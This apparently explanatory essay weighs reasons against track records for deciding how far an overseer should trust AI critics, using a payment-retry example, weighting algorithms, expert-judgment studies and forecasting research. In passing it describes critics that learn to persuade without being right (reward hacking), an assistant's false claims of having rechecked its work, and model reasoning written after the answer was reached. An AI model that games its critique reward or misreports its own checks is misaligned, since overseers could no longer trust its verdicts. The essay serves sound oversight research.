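# Should Overseers Weight AI Critiques by Reasoning Quality or by Track Record?

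## What does it mean to weight a critic by its reasons or by its record?

AI systems now produce code, analyses and advice far faster than people can check them, so organisations increasingly use other AI systems to check them. These checkers sometimes disagree, and someone then has to decide how much weight to give each verdict. The two obvious guides are the reasons each checker gives and how often it has been right before.

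Suppose an AI system submits a change to an online shop's code that resends a payment request if the payment provider does not answer within five seconds. Two AI models review the change. The first argues in four paragraphs that it would sometimes charge customers twice, because the provider sometimes charges the card without answering and would treat the second request, which has a new transaction number, as a new purchase. The second says the change looks correct and approves it. The engineer who must accept or reject the change has never worked with this provider and cannot tell on her own which model is right. She knows that in their last hundred reviews, the first model was right 64 times and the second 88 times.

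The engineer is the *overseer*, the person or system that must decide whether an AI's work is acceptable. The two reviewing models are *critics*, which examine the work and say whether and why it is wrong. A *critique* is a critic's verdict together with its reasons, and the *rationale* is the written reasons alone. The terse critic's rationale is nearly empty. The *judge* reads the critiques and gives the deciding verdict, and can be the engineer herself or a third model. *Ground truth* is the right answer used to score a verdict, in this case whether customers do get charged twice. The overseer often learns it after the decision, and sometimes never does.

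An overseer who weights by reasons gives more influence to the verdict whose rationale looks better, and in this case refuses the change. An overseer who weights by record gives more influence to the critic with the higher measured accuracy on past cases, and accepts the change. Both kinds of weighting can be a matter of degree, and there are established mathematical methods for calculating a critic's weight from its record.

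A rationale is evidence about this change, while a record is evidence about the critic across many changes and bears on this one only so far as it resembles the others. An engineer who knew only the terse critic's score would be about 88% confident in its approval of this change, and equally confident in its approval of any other. The four paragraphs give her something specific to look up. If the documentation shows that the provider recognises repeat requests only by transaction number, the objection stands, and the score of 64 out of 100 for the critic that raised it hardly matters any more. If she cannot follow the objection at all, she is left with an impression that the critic seems to know about payments, which is a guess based on one example.

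"Reasoning quality" can mean at least three things. *Apparent reasoning quality* is how good a rationale looks to whoever rates it. *Soundness* is whether its premises are true and support its conclusion. *Checkability* is whether a particular overseer has the time, knowledge and tools to find out if it is sound. The four paragraphs might be articulate but wrong, because the provider also matches repeat requests by card and amount. An overseer may need only a minute to refute a false claim that line 40 divides by zero, yet be unable to check a sound proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

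*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates these properties. Five large language models (LLMs) acted as overseers on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. The recommendation was either right or broke exactly one criterion, and the review that exposed the fault was always on the screen. The researchers attached purported accounts of how the assistant had made its choice. In the most elaborate account, the assistant claimed to have rechecked the criterion at issue and confirmed that it was met. On the flawed items this was false, so the account looked more rigorous without being sounder. The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. The label let an overseer connect a complaint about an $80 meal to a particular restaurant, without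 changing the recommendation or the content of the evidence. Without labels, overseers said they couldn't make that connection in about 60% of their wrongful rejections. With labels, they no longer gave this reason.

An overseer who needs help usually cannot directly see whether a critic's reasons are sound, so weighting by reasons mostly means weighting by how sound they appear, unless the critic has made them checkable. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ask AI systems to do this by stating claims in a form that someone could prove wrong and giving the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. They contrast this with the step-by-step reasoning that current models write out, which can be a plausible story for an answer the model had already reached.

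### A novice between two experts

Philosophers worked on this problem well before anyone had AI critics to compare. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts while remaining a layperson. By assumption the novice has no opinions in the field that she would stake anything on, so she cannot simply see which expert agrees with her. Goldman listed five sources of evidence she might use:

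- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", which include formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' past track records.

Goldman was cautious about arguments. Much of what an expert says is *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true, while *exoteric* statements are ones she can check. Goldman distinguished two ways an argument can justify belief. In *direct* argumentative justification, the hearer becomes justified in accepting the premises and the support they give the conclusion, and so accepts the conclusion. In *indirect* argumentative justification, she infers from how the experts argue which of them knows more. For example, one expert might offer an apparent rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while the other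 expert offers none in return. The novice cannot judge the quality of the rebuttals, but she can notice which expert offers them. Goldman considered this a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. He put less trust in quickness and smoothness, which a well-coached witness can also display.

The engineer who looks up the transaction numbers is seeking direct justification. If she sides with the long critique because it sounds expert, she is relying on indirect justification. She is then judging the critic, even though she may think she is following the argument.

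Agreement among experts has a trap in it, which Goldman set out with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. How far their joint belief should move the novice depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false. That ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

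If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This can hold even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Two critics built on the same underlying model could easily be related in roughly this way. They would then have *correlated errors*, meaning that both tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. Even when a question is beyond her, she may be able to score the answers later, because a statement can be esoteric (beyond a novice's ability to judge) at one time and exoteric (within it) at another. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions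 right must have some knowledge or method that the novice lacks, especially when the question has thousands of possible answers and luck is a poor explanation. Successful repairs are similar evidence, since a car owner can see that the car runs again. But Goldman conceded that novices will only occasionally have such records, and a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses.

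Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from track records. They argue that if an authority reliably does better than you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two will only lower your accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this view for AI systems. An opaque system with an impressive score can look infallible, and its users may assume that it has already accounted for what they know. Lange argues that users should treat the system's output as one weighty reason among others. They should hold back from deferring if the question falls outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The last condition arguably applies to the engineer, since nothing in the terse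 approval suggests that the critic took transaction numbers into account.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) makes the most thorough objection to Goldman. Levy accepts that people use all five criteria and that the criteria are the right ones, but denies that novices can apply them well in the disputes where they most need help, because applying them takes expertise. Smooth rebuttals show familiarity with the subject and rhetorical skill, so a well-prepared debater can be expected to outshine a genuine expert who lacks that skill. Track records are also less clear than they look. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the car needed them. In long-running disputes, experts also disagree about what counts as success, as economists and epidemiologists did over lockdowns. Levy adds that disputes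 tend not to last when a record is plain to everyone, because the record has usually settled them already.

Thomas Grundmann is similarly doubtful in his chapter *Experts*. He writes that a quack may debate as well as a competent expert, or better, and that track records help laypeople only in particular cases within predictive fields. He would rather laypeople rely on agreement among scientists.

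On debating skill the critics seem to me-too-familiar ground for AI: a language model's fluency costs it nothing.

A model can argue fluently whether or not it is right, so fluency is weak evidence of expertise. Levy's doubts about track records have less force for AI critics than for human witnesses, because an overseer can quickly test a critic on a thousand old code changes whose bugs are now known. But she cannot score it on questions that nobody has answered, and whether a score on old bugs carries over to new kinds of work is the sort of question Levy says novices cannot judge. Marchal and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow. They argue that if AI systems come to know more than people do in some field, evaluators will have to judge the plausibility, testability and internal consistency of the reasoning instead of the accuracy of the outputs. Testability seems the most useful of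 these, since a false account can easily be plausible and consistent.

### Scoring a record

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match ground truth, so a critic that is right about 88 of 100 code changes has an accuracy of 88%. It doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a reported bug that doesn't exist, as when a critic warns of a double charge that could never happen. A *false negative* is a missed bug, as when a critic approves code that charges customers twice.

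The difference can change how the engineer should read the two records. Suppose 12 of the last hundred changes had bugs. The terse critic could have scored 88 by approving everything without looking, in which case its approvals carry no information. The long-winded critic could have scored 64 by catching all 12 bugs and raising false alarms on 36 of the 88 sound changes. Only a quarter of its alarms would then be right (12 out of 48), but that is about double the base rate of 12%. An engineer weighting by record would then have good reason to listen to the less accurate critic.

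Something like this happens with real models. In the restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the overseers caught at least 99% of the planted errors, however detailed the assistant's account was. But the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed one, so it rejected more work without getting better at telling good work from bad.

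Whether a mistake is a false positive or a false negative depends on what counts as positive. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) study judges who label answers as correct or incorrect, so a false positive is a wrong answer labeled correct. They consider this the worse mistake when the verdict is used as a training reward, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer.

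The *Brier score* is the usual measure for critics that give a probability instead of a yes or no. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A critic that puts the chance of a bug at 90% scores 0.01 if there is a bug and 0.81 if there is none. Lower scores are better, and a critic that always says 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. A critic that correctly believes a bug is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

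### Where overseers face the choice

In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own answer, because forcing it to defend one it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. They also describe two ways a judge can treat a critic's speech. The judge can verify it as a claim, which uses the critic's reasons, or summarise it as testimony, which requires knowing how reliable the critic is.

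Model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics also report problems that do not exist. Developers face the same choice when they train critics, since they can reward a critic for persuading its reader or for matching ground truth. A critic that learns to persuade without being right is *reward hacking*, which means it raises its training score without doing the intended task better.

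An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. Developers use them to score benchmarks, and companies use them in code review and content moderation. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, and whoever runs it must decide whether to weight them equally. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) model a similar arrangement based on academic conferences, where reviewers vote on a paper and senior chairs decide how much each reviewer's vote should count. They note that when decisions repeat, past performance can be used to estimate each reviewer's competence, but a chair has often seen too few of a reviewer's past verdicts to do this. Chairs can also misjudge reviewers. In the simulations, adding a second chair rarely helped, and in some cases the risk of a poor chair was reason enough to have none.

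## How is a track record turned into a weight?

If the engineer weights by record, her 88% critic should count for more than her 64% one, but it isn't obvious how much more, or whether two weaker critics who agree should outvote a stronger one. Probability theory gives an exact answer when the overseer knows how accurate each critic is. Most of the difficulty is in estimating that accuracy.

### The best weight for a known accuracy

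Suppose that each critic gives a yes-or-no verdict and is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is true. Suppose also that the critics make their mistakes independently, and that a bug is as likely as not before anyone has looked. If a critic with accuracy p reports a bug, that report is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the bug exists as when it doesn't. For a 90% critic the ratio is 9. Because the mistakes are independent, the overseer can multiply the ratios of all the critics who report a bug and divide by the ratios of all those who don't, which gives the odds that the bug exists. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each critic gets the weight

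w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the overseer sides with whichever verdict has the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

Suppose a critic who is right 90% of the time reports a bug, and two who are each right 70% of the time see none. The first has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together before rounding, so the first narrowly outweighs them. The odds in its favour are 9 ÷ (7/3)², or about 1.65 to 1, which makes the bug about 62% likely. Two dissenters who were each right 75% of the time would exactly balance the 90% critic.

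A critic that is right 50% of the time gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, since its verdict is evidence for the opposite answer. A critic's weight doesn't depend on who else is on the panel. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five reviewers, three of them right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. The best reviewer's weight of 2.2 exceeds the other four weights combined, so the optimal rule is to follow that reviewer alone, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for a simple majority. The weights needn't be exact to capture most of this gain. A poor set of weights that still ranked the reviewers correctly reached 89.8%.

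If a critic misses bugs at one rate and raises false alarms at another, the same reasoning gives it two weights. The weight of a bug report is the logarithm of a ratio, the rate at which the critic reports bugs in buggy code over the rate at which it reports them in correct code. The weight of an approval is the logarithm of the rate at which it approves correct code over the rate at which it approves buggy code. A critic that approves everything has a rate of 1 for both, so its approvals have a weight of ln(1/1), which is zero.

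Of the other assumptions, Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence truly restrictive, because an overseer can easily estimate the base rate of bugs and add it to the sum. Correlated errors violate independence.

When accuracies are estimated, a critic that has been right five times out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. If two such critics disagree, the sum is meaningless. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For short records, they analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It is always finite, but it undervalues outstanding critics. In the example above, the 90% critic would get 0.4 and the other two 0.2 each, so the two together would tie with the 90% critic. A Bayesian overseer can do better by starting with a view of how accurate critics tend to be. If she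 at first treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a critic with k right answers out of m gets a weight of ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). A critic with five right out of five then gets 1.79, slightly less than the 1.92 for one with 88 out of 100.

### Weights that change after each case

An overseer can also start with no record and adjust the weights as answers come in. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives every member of a pool a starting weight of one and follows the side with the larger total. When that side is wrong, the algorithm reduces the weight of each member on it, multiplying by a fixed factor β below one. (The guarantees also hold if the weights change after every case.) With β = 0, a critic is eliminated for good the first time it errs along with the winning side, while with β = ½ it can recover from an unlucky start.

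This rule limits the overseer to about 2.4 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes, where m is the number of mistakes made by the best of N critics. Each time the overseer errs, critics holding at least half of the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights (β = ½) reduces the total to at most three quarters of what it was. The total is never less than the weight of the best critic, which is halved at most once for each of that critic's mistakes. Together, these two facts give the bound. With ten critics, the best of which errs 100 times, the overseer makes at most 248 mistakes. The bound requires no assumptions about independence or how the cases arise, so it holds even for the least favourable sequence of cases.

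A factor of 2.4 is a lot to lose, and randomising removes most of it. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, describe a gambler who splits each wager among his friends according to how well they have been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, gives each critic a share proportional to e^(−η × errors so far), where η sets how harshly it penalises errors. The overseer can pick one critic at random according to these shares and adopt its verdict. Her *regret* is the number of errors she expects to make beyond those of the best single critic. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound for T cases and N critics, with η = √(8 ln N / T):

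regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For 1,000 cases and ten critics, the bound is about 34 extra errors. Each error cuts a critic's weight by about 13%, and an overseer whose best critic errs 100 times should expect at most 134 errors, an excess of 3.4 per hundred cases. If she tuned η for the length of the run, the excess would be at most 10.7 per hundred over 100 cases and 1.1 per hundred over 10,000. A pool of a thousand critics would raise the bound for 1,000 cases only to 59. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case, though on easier data, following whichever critic has the fewest errors so far may do much better.

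Hedge is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best critic, which is not much use if all the critics are bad. This guarantee also doesn't account for the gain from combining critics. Three independent critics, each right 80% of the time, reach 89.6% accuracy by majority vote, but Hedge's guarantee only compares the overseer with one critic at 80%. Over a long run, Hedge concentrates its weight on the critic with the fewest errors, whereas log-odds weighting keeps using all of them. In case the best critic changes, Littlestone and Warmuth offer a variant that never lets a weight fall below a set minimum, so a critic with a bad record can regain influence quickly.

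### Weighting experts by test questions

Risk analysts have long weighted human experts by performance, using Roger Cooke's *classical model*. The experts answer the questions of interest, which existing data cannot settle, and also *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the analysts can check later. For each quantity, an expert gives a range of values with probabilities attached. The analysts score each expert's *statistical accuracy*, which is how plausible the results would be if the expert's probabilities were right. If seven out of ten true values fell outside an expert's 90% ranges, the chance of such a poor result from a well-calibrated expert would be about one in 110,000. The analysts also score *information*, which is how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can play safe by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two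 scores, and experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy usually get no weight.

Most experts do badly on the first score. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

The choice of score matters as much as the weighting formula. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagines two forecasters who each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given 5%, on 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the rest. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and so does better on statistical accuracy. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17 (lower is better). An overseer who only has to accept or reject would also want the second,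 because a cutoff at 50% would make every decision right.

Weighting experts by their answers to test questions did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies, when judged on the same questions that set the weights. That is a weak test because the weights were fitted to those answers. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions left out of the weighting. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

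Cooke replied that this procedure is biased. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly and lowers the weight of those who answered it well, so the combined forecast moves towards the wrong answer each time. He instead split the questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of 26 runs. He put the probability of this by chance at 0.0012, but the standard calculation gives about 0.005, and even that assumes that two runs with the same experts are independent.

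*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports the larger test. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones, but they won because they were about twice as informative. So the record was useful for finding experts who gave narrower ranges without losing too much reliability, but it didn't make the combined forecast better calibrated. Independent results are mixed. Of two analyses by Lin and Cheng, one of 28 studies found a significant advantage and one of 40 found none, though Colson and Cooke, who describe both, question some of the figures.

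### How many verdicts does a record need?

The panels in those 33 studies answered between 7 and 17 calibration questions each, which is very few for telling experts apart by yes-or-no accuracy. A standard formula gives the number of scored verdicts that each of two critics needs if an overseer is to detect a difference between accuracies p and q:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

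The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a critic that scores 80% from one that scores 70% takes about 290 verdicts from each. A gap between 90% and 70% takes only about 60, but one between 90% and 88% takes about 3,800. The engineer's hundred reviews are enough to conclude that 88 is better than 64, but far too few to rank several critics that score in the high eighties.

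She needs more reviews when errors are rare. If 12% of code changes have bugs and she wants to tell a critic that catches 80% of them from one that catches 70%, the 290 cases must all be changes with bugs, so she needs about 2,400 reviews. The weight itself is also uncertain. For a critic whose true accuracy is 90%, a hundred verdicts give a weight of 2.20 with a standard error of about 0.33. The two 70% critics in the earlier example had a combined weight of 1.69, which is close enough to leave in doubt whether the 90% critic should outweigh them.

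### Why equal weights often win

Weighting critics by a short track record can make an overseer less accurate than ignoring the record. If three critics are each right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a simple majority is right 78% of the time. When the overseer scores each critic on ten cases, there is a 38% chance that at least one gets nine or more right by luck. If one gets nine and the others seven, the log-odds formula gives the lucky critic a weight of 2.20 and the other two a combined weight of 1.69. The lucky critic then always outvotes the other two, so the overseer's accuracy falls to 70%.

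Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts beat combinations with carefully optimised weights, a finding Stock and Watson named the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it through decades of studies and competitions. Most researchers attribute it to estimation error. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they aren't affected by luck in the track record. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that estimated weights can vary so much that they often end up further from the optimum than equal weights are. Optimising the weights also gains little when the forecasters are about equally good, because the best weights are then nearly equal.

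*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes part of this account. It shows that estimating the weights adds almost no variability to the usual comparison between two combinations. The noise comes from the forecasting models and can hide even large differences between weightings. If so, some optimised weights may be better than the usual tests can detect. Either way, an overseer with a short record cannot show that her weights help.

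With more data, learned weights can perform well. In the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series, the second most accurate method learned its weights by pooling information from many series. For short histories, *Forecast combinations* recommends equal weights or weights that ignore the correlations between forecasters' errors, because those correlations are hard to estimate. Another approach is to drop the weak forecasters and move the remaining weights closer to equal.

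The puzzle mostly concerns forecasters of similar quality, so it may not fully apply to AI critics, which can differ much more. Abramowitz and colleagues note that a simple majority can come close to the optimum when every reviewer is better than chance, but not when some are worse. It therefore seems sensible to use a short record first to remove bad critics, which takes much less data than setting precise weights for the good ones.

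### When the work changes

All of these calculations assume that a critic will be as accurate on new cases as on old ones. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to a driving critic when that assumption failed. The critic scored trajectories proposed by a self-driving policy, the model that controls where the car goes. It was trained on 20,000 camera frames from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, labeled with the true driving score, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers tested it on other frames from those cities and on frames from Boston, which was not in its training data. They counted a trajectory as a false positive if its true score was zero but the critic rated it above its threshold.

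| Test frames | False-positive rate | Rank correlation with true score | Critic's pick compared with policy's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop's evaluation frames | 0.164 | 0.74 | +0.010 |
| Unseen drives in the same cities | 0.18 | 0.73 | +0.006 |
| Boston | 0.383 | 0.40 | −0.042 |

A careful overseer would run a check like the one in the second row, and the result would have reassured her. The critic was almost as reliable on new drives from familiar cities. But in Boston its false-positive rate more than doubled, and following its advice made the driving worse. No policy had trained on the critic's choices before these measurements, so none had yet learned to exploit its weaknesses.

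If the critic approves good trajectories equally often in both places, the proper weight of its approval falls by ln(0.383/0.164), or 0.85. That is as much as the entire weight of a critic that is right 70% of the time, and an overseer who kept using the old record would not know to subtract it.

A more accurate critic wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In a separate set of runs, Huang and colleagues found driving policies that really improved on the familiar frames, by 0.047 to 0.058, but got worse in Boston, by 0.075 to 0.107. A judge with the exact scores for the familiar frames would still have kept 8 of the 15 candidates. These policies also got worse on unseen drives in the familiar cities, where the critic had performed well, so it is hard to know in advance which kind of unfamiliarity will matter. More generally, the researchers prove that the same results under familiar conditions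 are compatible with either a gain or a loss elsewhere, so a rule that uses only those results has to treat both cases the same way.

An overseer can keep separate records for different kinds of work, but each record needs its own few hundred verdicts. She can also give recent cases more weight, as forecasters do when conditions change. *Forecast combinations* warns that too short a window of recent cases makes the weights noisy. Replacing the model behind a critic creates a similar problem, since the old record belongs to a different model.

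### When the right answer never arrives

Weighted majority and Hedge cannot update without ground truth, which is often missing for some decisions more than others. Customers may eventually discover a bug in a change the engineer accepts, but she will probably never learn whether a change she rejected would have worked. Her record will therefore contain many of the critics' missed bugs and few of their false alarms, which will make a critic that objects to everything look better than it is. To correct this, she would have to investigate some of the rejected changes.

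Some questions, such as whether a plan for storing nuclear waste will hold for ten thousand years, won't be answered in time to be useful. Experts are most needed where other data don't exist, and, as Colson and Cooke observe in their 2018 article, this also makes their accuracy hard to measure. The classical model uses calibration questions in place of the real ones. The 26 wins out of 33 therefore show that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others. Analysts can seldom check whether it also predicts performance on the real questions, because they rarely observe the quantities they asked about.

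AI critics have an advantage here, because an overseer can plant known errors in otherwise sound work and count how many each critic finds. She can do this thousands of times to get a large enough sample. But she can only plant kinds of error that somebody already knows how to make and recognise, so a critic that finds them all may still miss a kind that nobody has thought of. Some methods estimate accuracy without right answers, from how often critics agree with one another, but they need assumptions about how the critics' errors are related. Without such a method, the overseer has a record on substitute questions and must judge how closely they resemble the real one, which Levy doubts a novice can do.

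## Do better written reasons go with more accurate forecasts?

An overseer with no usable track record to consult can still read the critics' rationales. How much weight those rationales deserve depends partly on whether critics whose reasons look better are right more often. To find out, researchers need thousands of rationales attached to verdicts whose correctness later became known. Few professions keep such material, but forecasting tournaments do. Participants estimate the probability of events such as a missile test or a change of government, many write a few sentences explaining their estimates, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

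Much of the evidence comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people made over a million forecasts. In December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster wrote that time was running out, the United States still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, and Kim Jong Un had not signalled that he would accept this.

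### Early attempts to read skill from text

Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, studied comments that forecasters wrote to explain their predictions. Other forecasters read these comments as tips, rated them on a five-point scale and could then revise their own forecasts. Tips with higher ratings persuaded more readers to revise, with a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. But the correlation between a tip's rating and whether the revisions improved the forecasts was only 0.01.

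The ratings mostly followed length. The square root of a tip's word count had a correlation of 0.59 with its rating and 0.02 with improvement. The wording gave some indication of which tips helped, since a model trained on it predicted improvement with a correlation of 0.21. Words such as "unlikely" and conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas" were more common in the tips that helped. Readers gave higher ratings to tips with numbers, quotations and news articles.

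In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) used trained classifiers instead of human readers to identify good forecasters by their wording. They ranked 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, by accuracy and selected the top and bottom 500. The best classifiers put about 70% of these people in the right group, compared with 50% expected by chance. The better forecasters wrote rationales that were nearly 50% longer, used less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often and expressed more uncertainty.

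Zong and colleagues also tested how well an overseer could judge a new forecaster. They took people whom the classifiers had not seen in training and ranked them by the first rationale each had written. Of the 100 people ranked highest, 64 to 67 belonged to the more accurate half, depending on the classifier. When they ranked people by the accuracy of that first forecast instead, the number was 62. One rationale therefore predicted accuracy about as well as one scored forecast, and an overseer can read it without waiting for the outcome. But one scored forecast is very little evidence, since it takes hundreds to tell a critic that is 80% accurate from one that is 70% accurate.

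The same researchers then compared the more and less accurate company earnings forecasts made by each of 19 financial analysts. Here the classifiers were right only about 60% of the time. On the forecasting site, people who expressed more uncertainty were better forecasters, but in the analysts' notes, forecasts with more uncertain language were less accurate. A possible explanation is that careful people use phrases like "it seems unlikely" more than others do, and use them more often on questions they know little about. An overseer who learns what good forecasters sound like may therefore still misjudge which of their forecasts to believe.

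Both of these studies mostly searched for whatever features of the text predicted accuracy. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) instead started from habits that psychologists already recommended, such as using a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases that suggests how often such things happen. When a 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would soon launch a missile, one forecaster noted the date of the last such launch, while another wrote about Kim's need for attention. Top forecasters used comparison classes more often and did more to weigh conflicting considerations against each other.

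### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

These tools relied on word lists and other crude signs, so they could miss a comparison class phrased in an unusual way. Language models can recognise one from a description of what to look for. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used language models for the largest test so far, in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They described 60 reasoning patterns in plain English and recorded in advance how they expected each to relate to accuracy. The patterns include "Gut Based", for forecasters who rely on instinct without evidence, and "Simplification Bias", for those who reduce a complicated situation to a simple story.

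The rationales came from the team that won ACE. Most of its 424,764 entries were useless for this purpose. Forecasters could pick stock phrases from a menu, and one of these, "Affirming prior forecast", appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept only the first rationale that each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. Half of the remaining 55,463 rationales had 35 words or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored every pattern in each rationale as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), at a total cost of about $400.

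The researchers then combined the scores into a *composite*, a weighted sum with weights chosen to predict accuracy. Their fitting method gives zero weight to patterns that add little, which left 19 patterns in the composite for single forecasts. They repeatedly set the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. A high composite therefore means that a rationale resembles those of forecasters who turned out to be right, whether or not a reader would admire it. In this sense the composite is also based on track record, though of ways of reasoning rather than particular people.

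Karvetski and colleagues measured the accuracy of each forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of up to 11 recent forecasts on the same question, which adjusts for the question's difficulty. The composite had a correlation of 0.19 with this measure, compared with 0.06 for a composite they built the same way from the older text-analysis tools. For a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

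The accuracy of a single forecast is hard to predict partly because of luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 30%. The first is the better forecaster, but one time in ten the event happens and she gets the worse score, 0.81 against 0.49. No method of reading rationales could predict when. Over a season, much of this luck averages out.

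Of the 23 patterns with a clear relationship to single-forecast accuracy, 21 went in the direction the researchers had predicted. Agreement between the rationale and the forecast had the largest positive weight, meaning that the forecast's number matches the outcome and degree of uncertainty expressed in the rationale. Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight.

GPT-4o's instructions included the forecast itself, which it needed to judge whether the words matched the number. The composite therefore scores the rationale and the forecast together, and some of its success may come from GPT-4o recognising odd forecasts. GPT-4o might also have remembered how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out. A later dataset largely addresses the second concern, because its questions were settled in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended, and the composite's correlations were only slightly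 lower, at 0.16 and 0.46.

The scores also depend on the prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar overall results to GPT-4o. But when the researchers prompted GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, instead of all 60 together, it labeled 497 of 500 rationales as clearly contradicting their own forecasts. An overseer who uses a model to grade reasons would need to test her prompt against known outcomes before trusting the grades.

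### The composite against past accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues next compared the composite with a track record. They took 990 cases in which a forecaster was active in two consecutive seasons and tried to predict accuracy in the second season from several kinds of information. The table gives the correlations with accuracy, averaged over three pairs of seasons.

| Information used | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
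|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Composite | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Average size of forecast revisions | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Composite from older text tools | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

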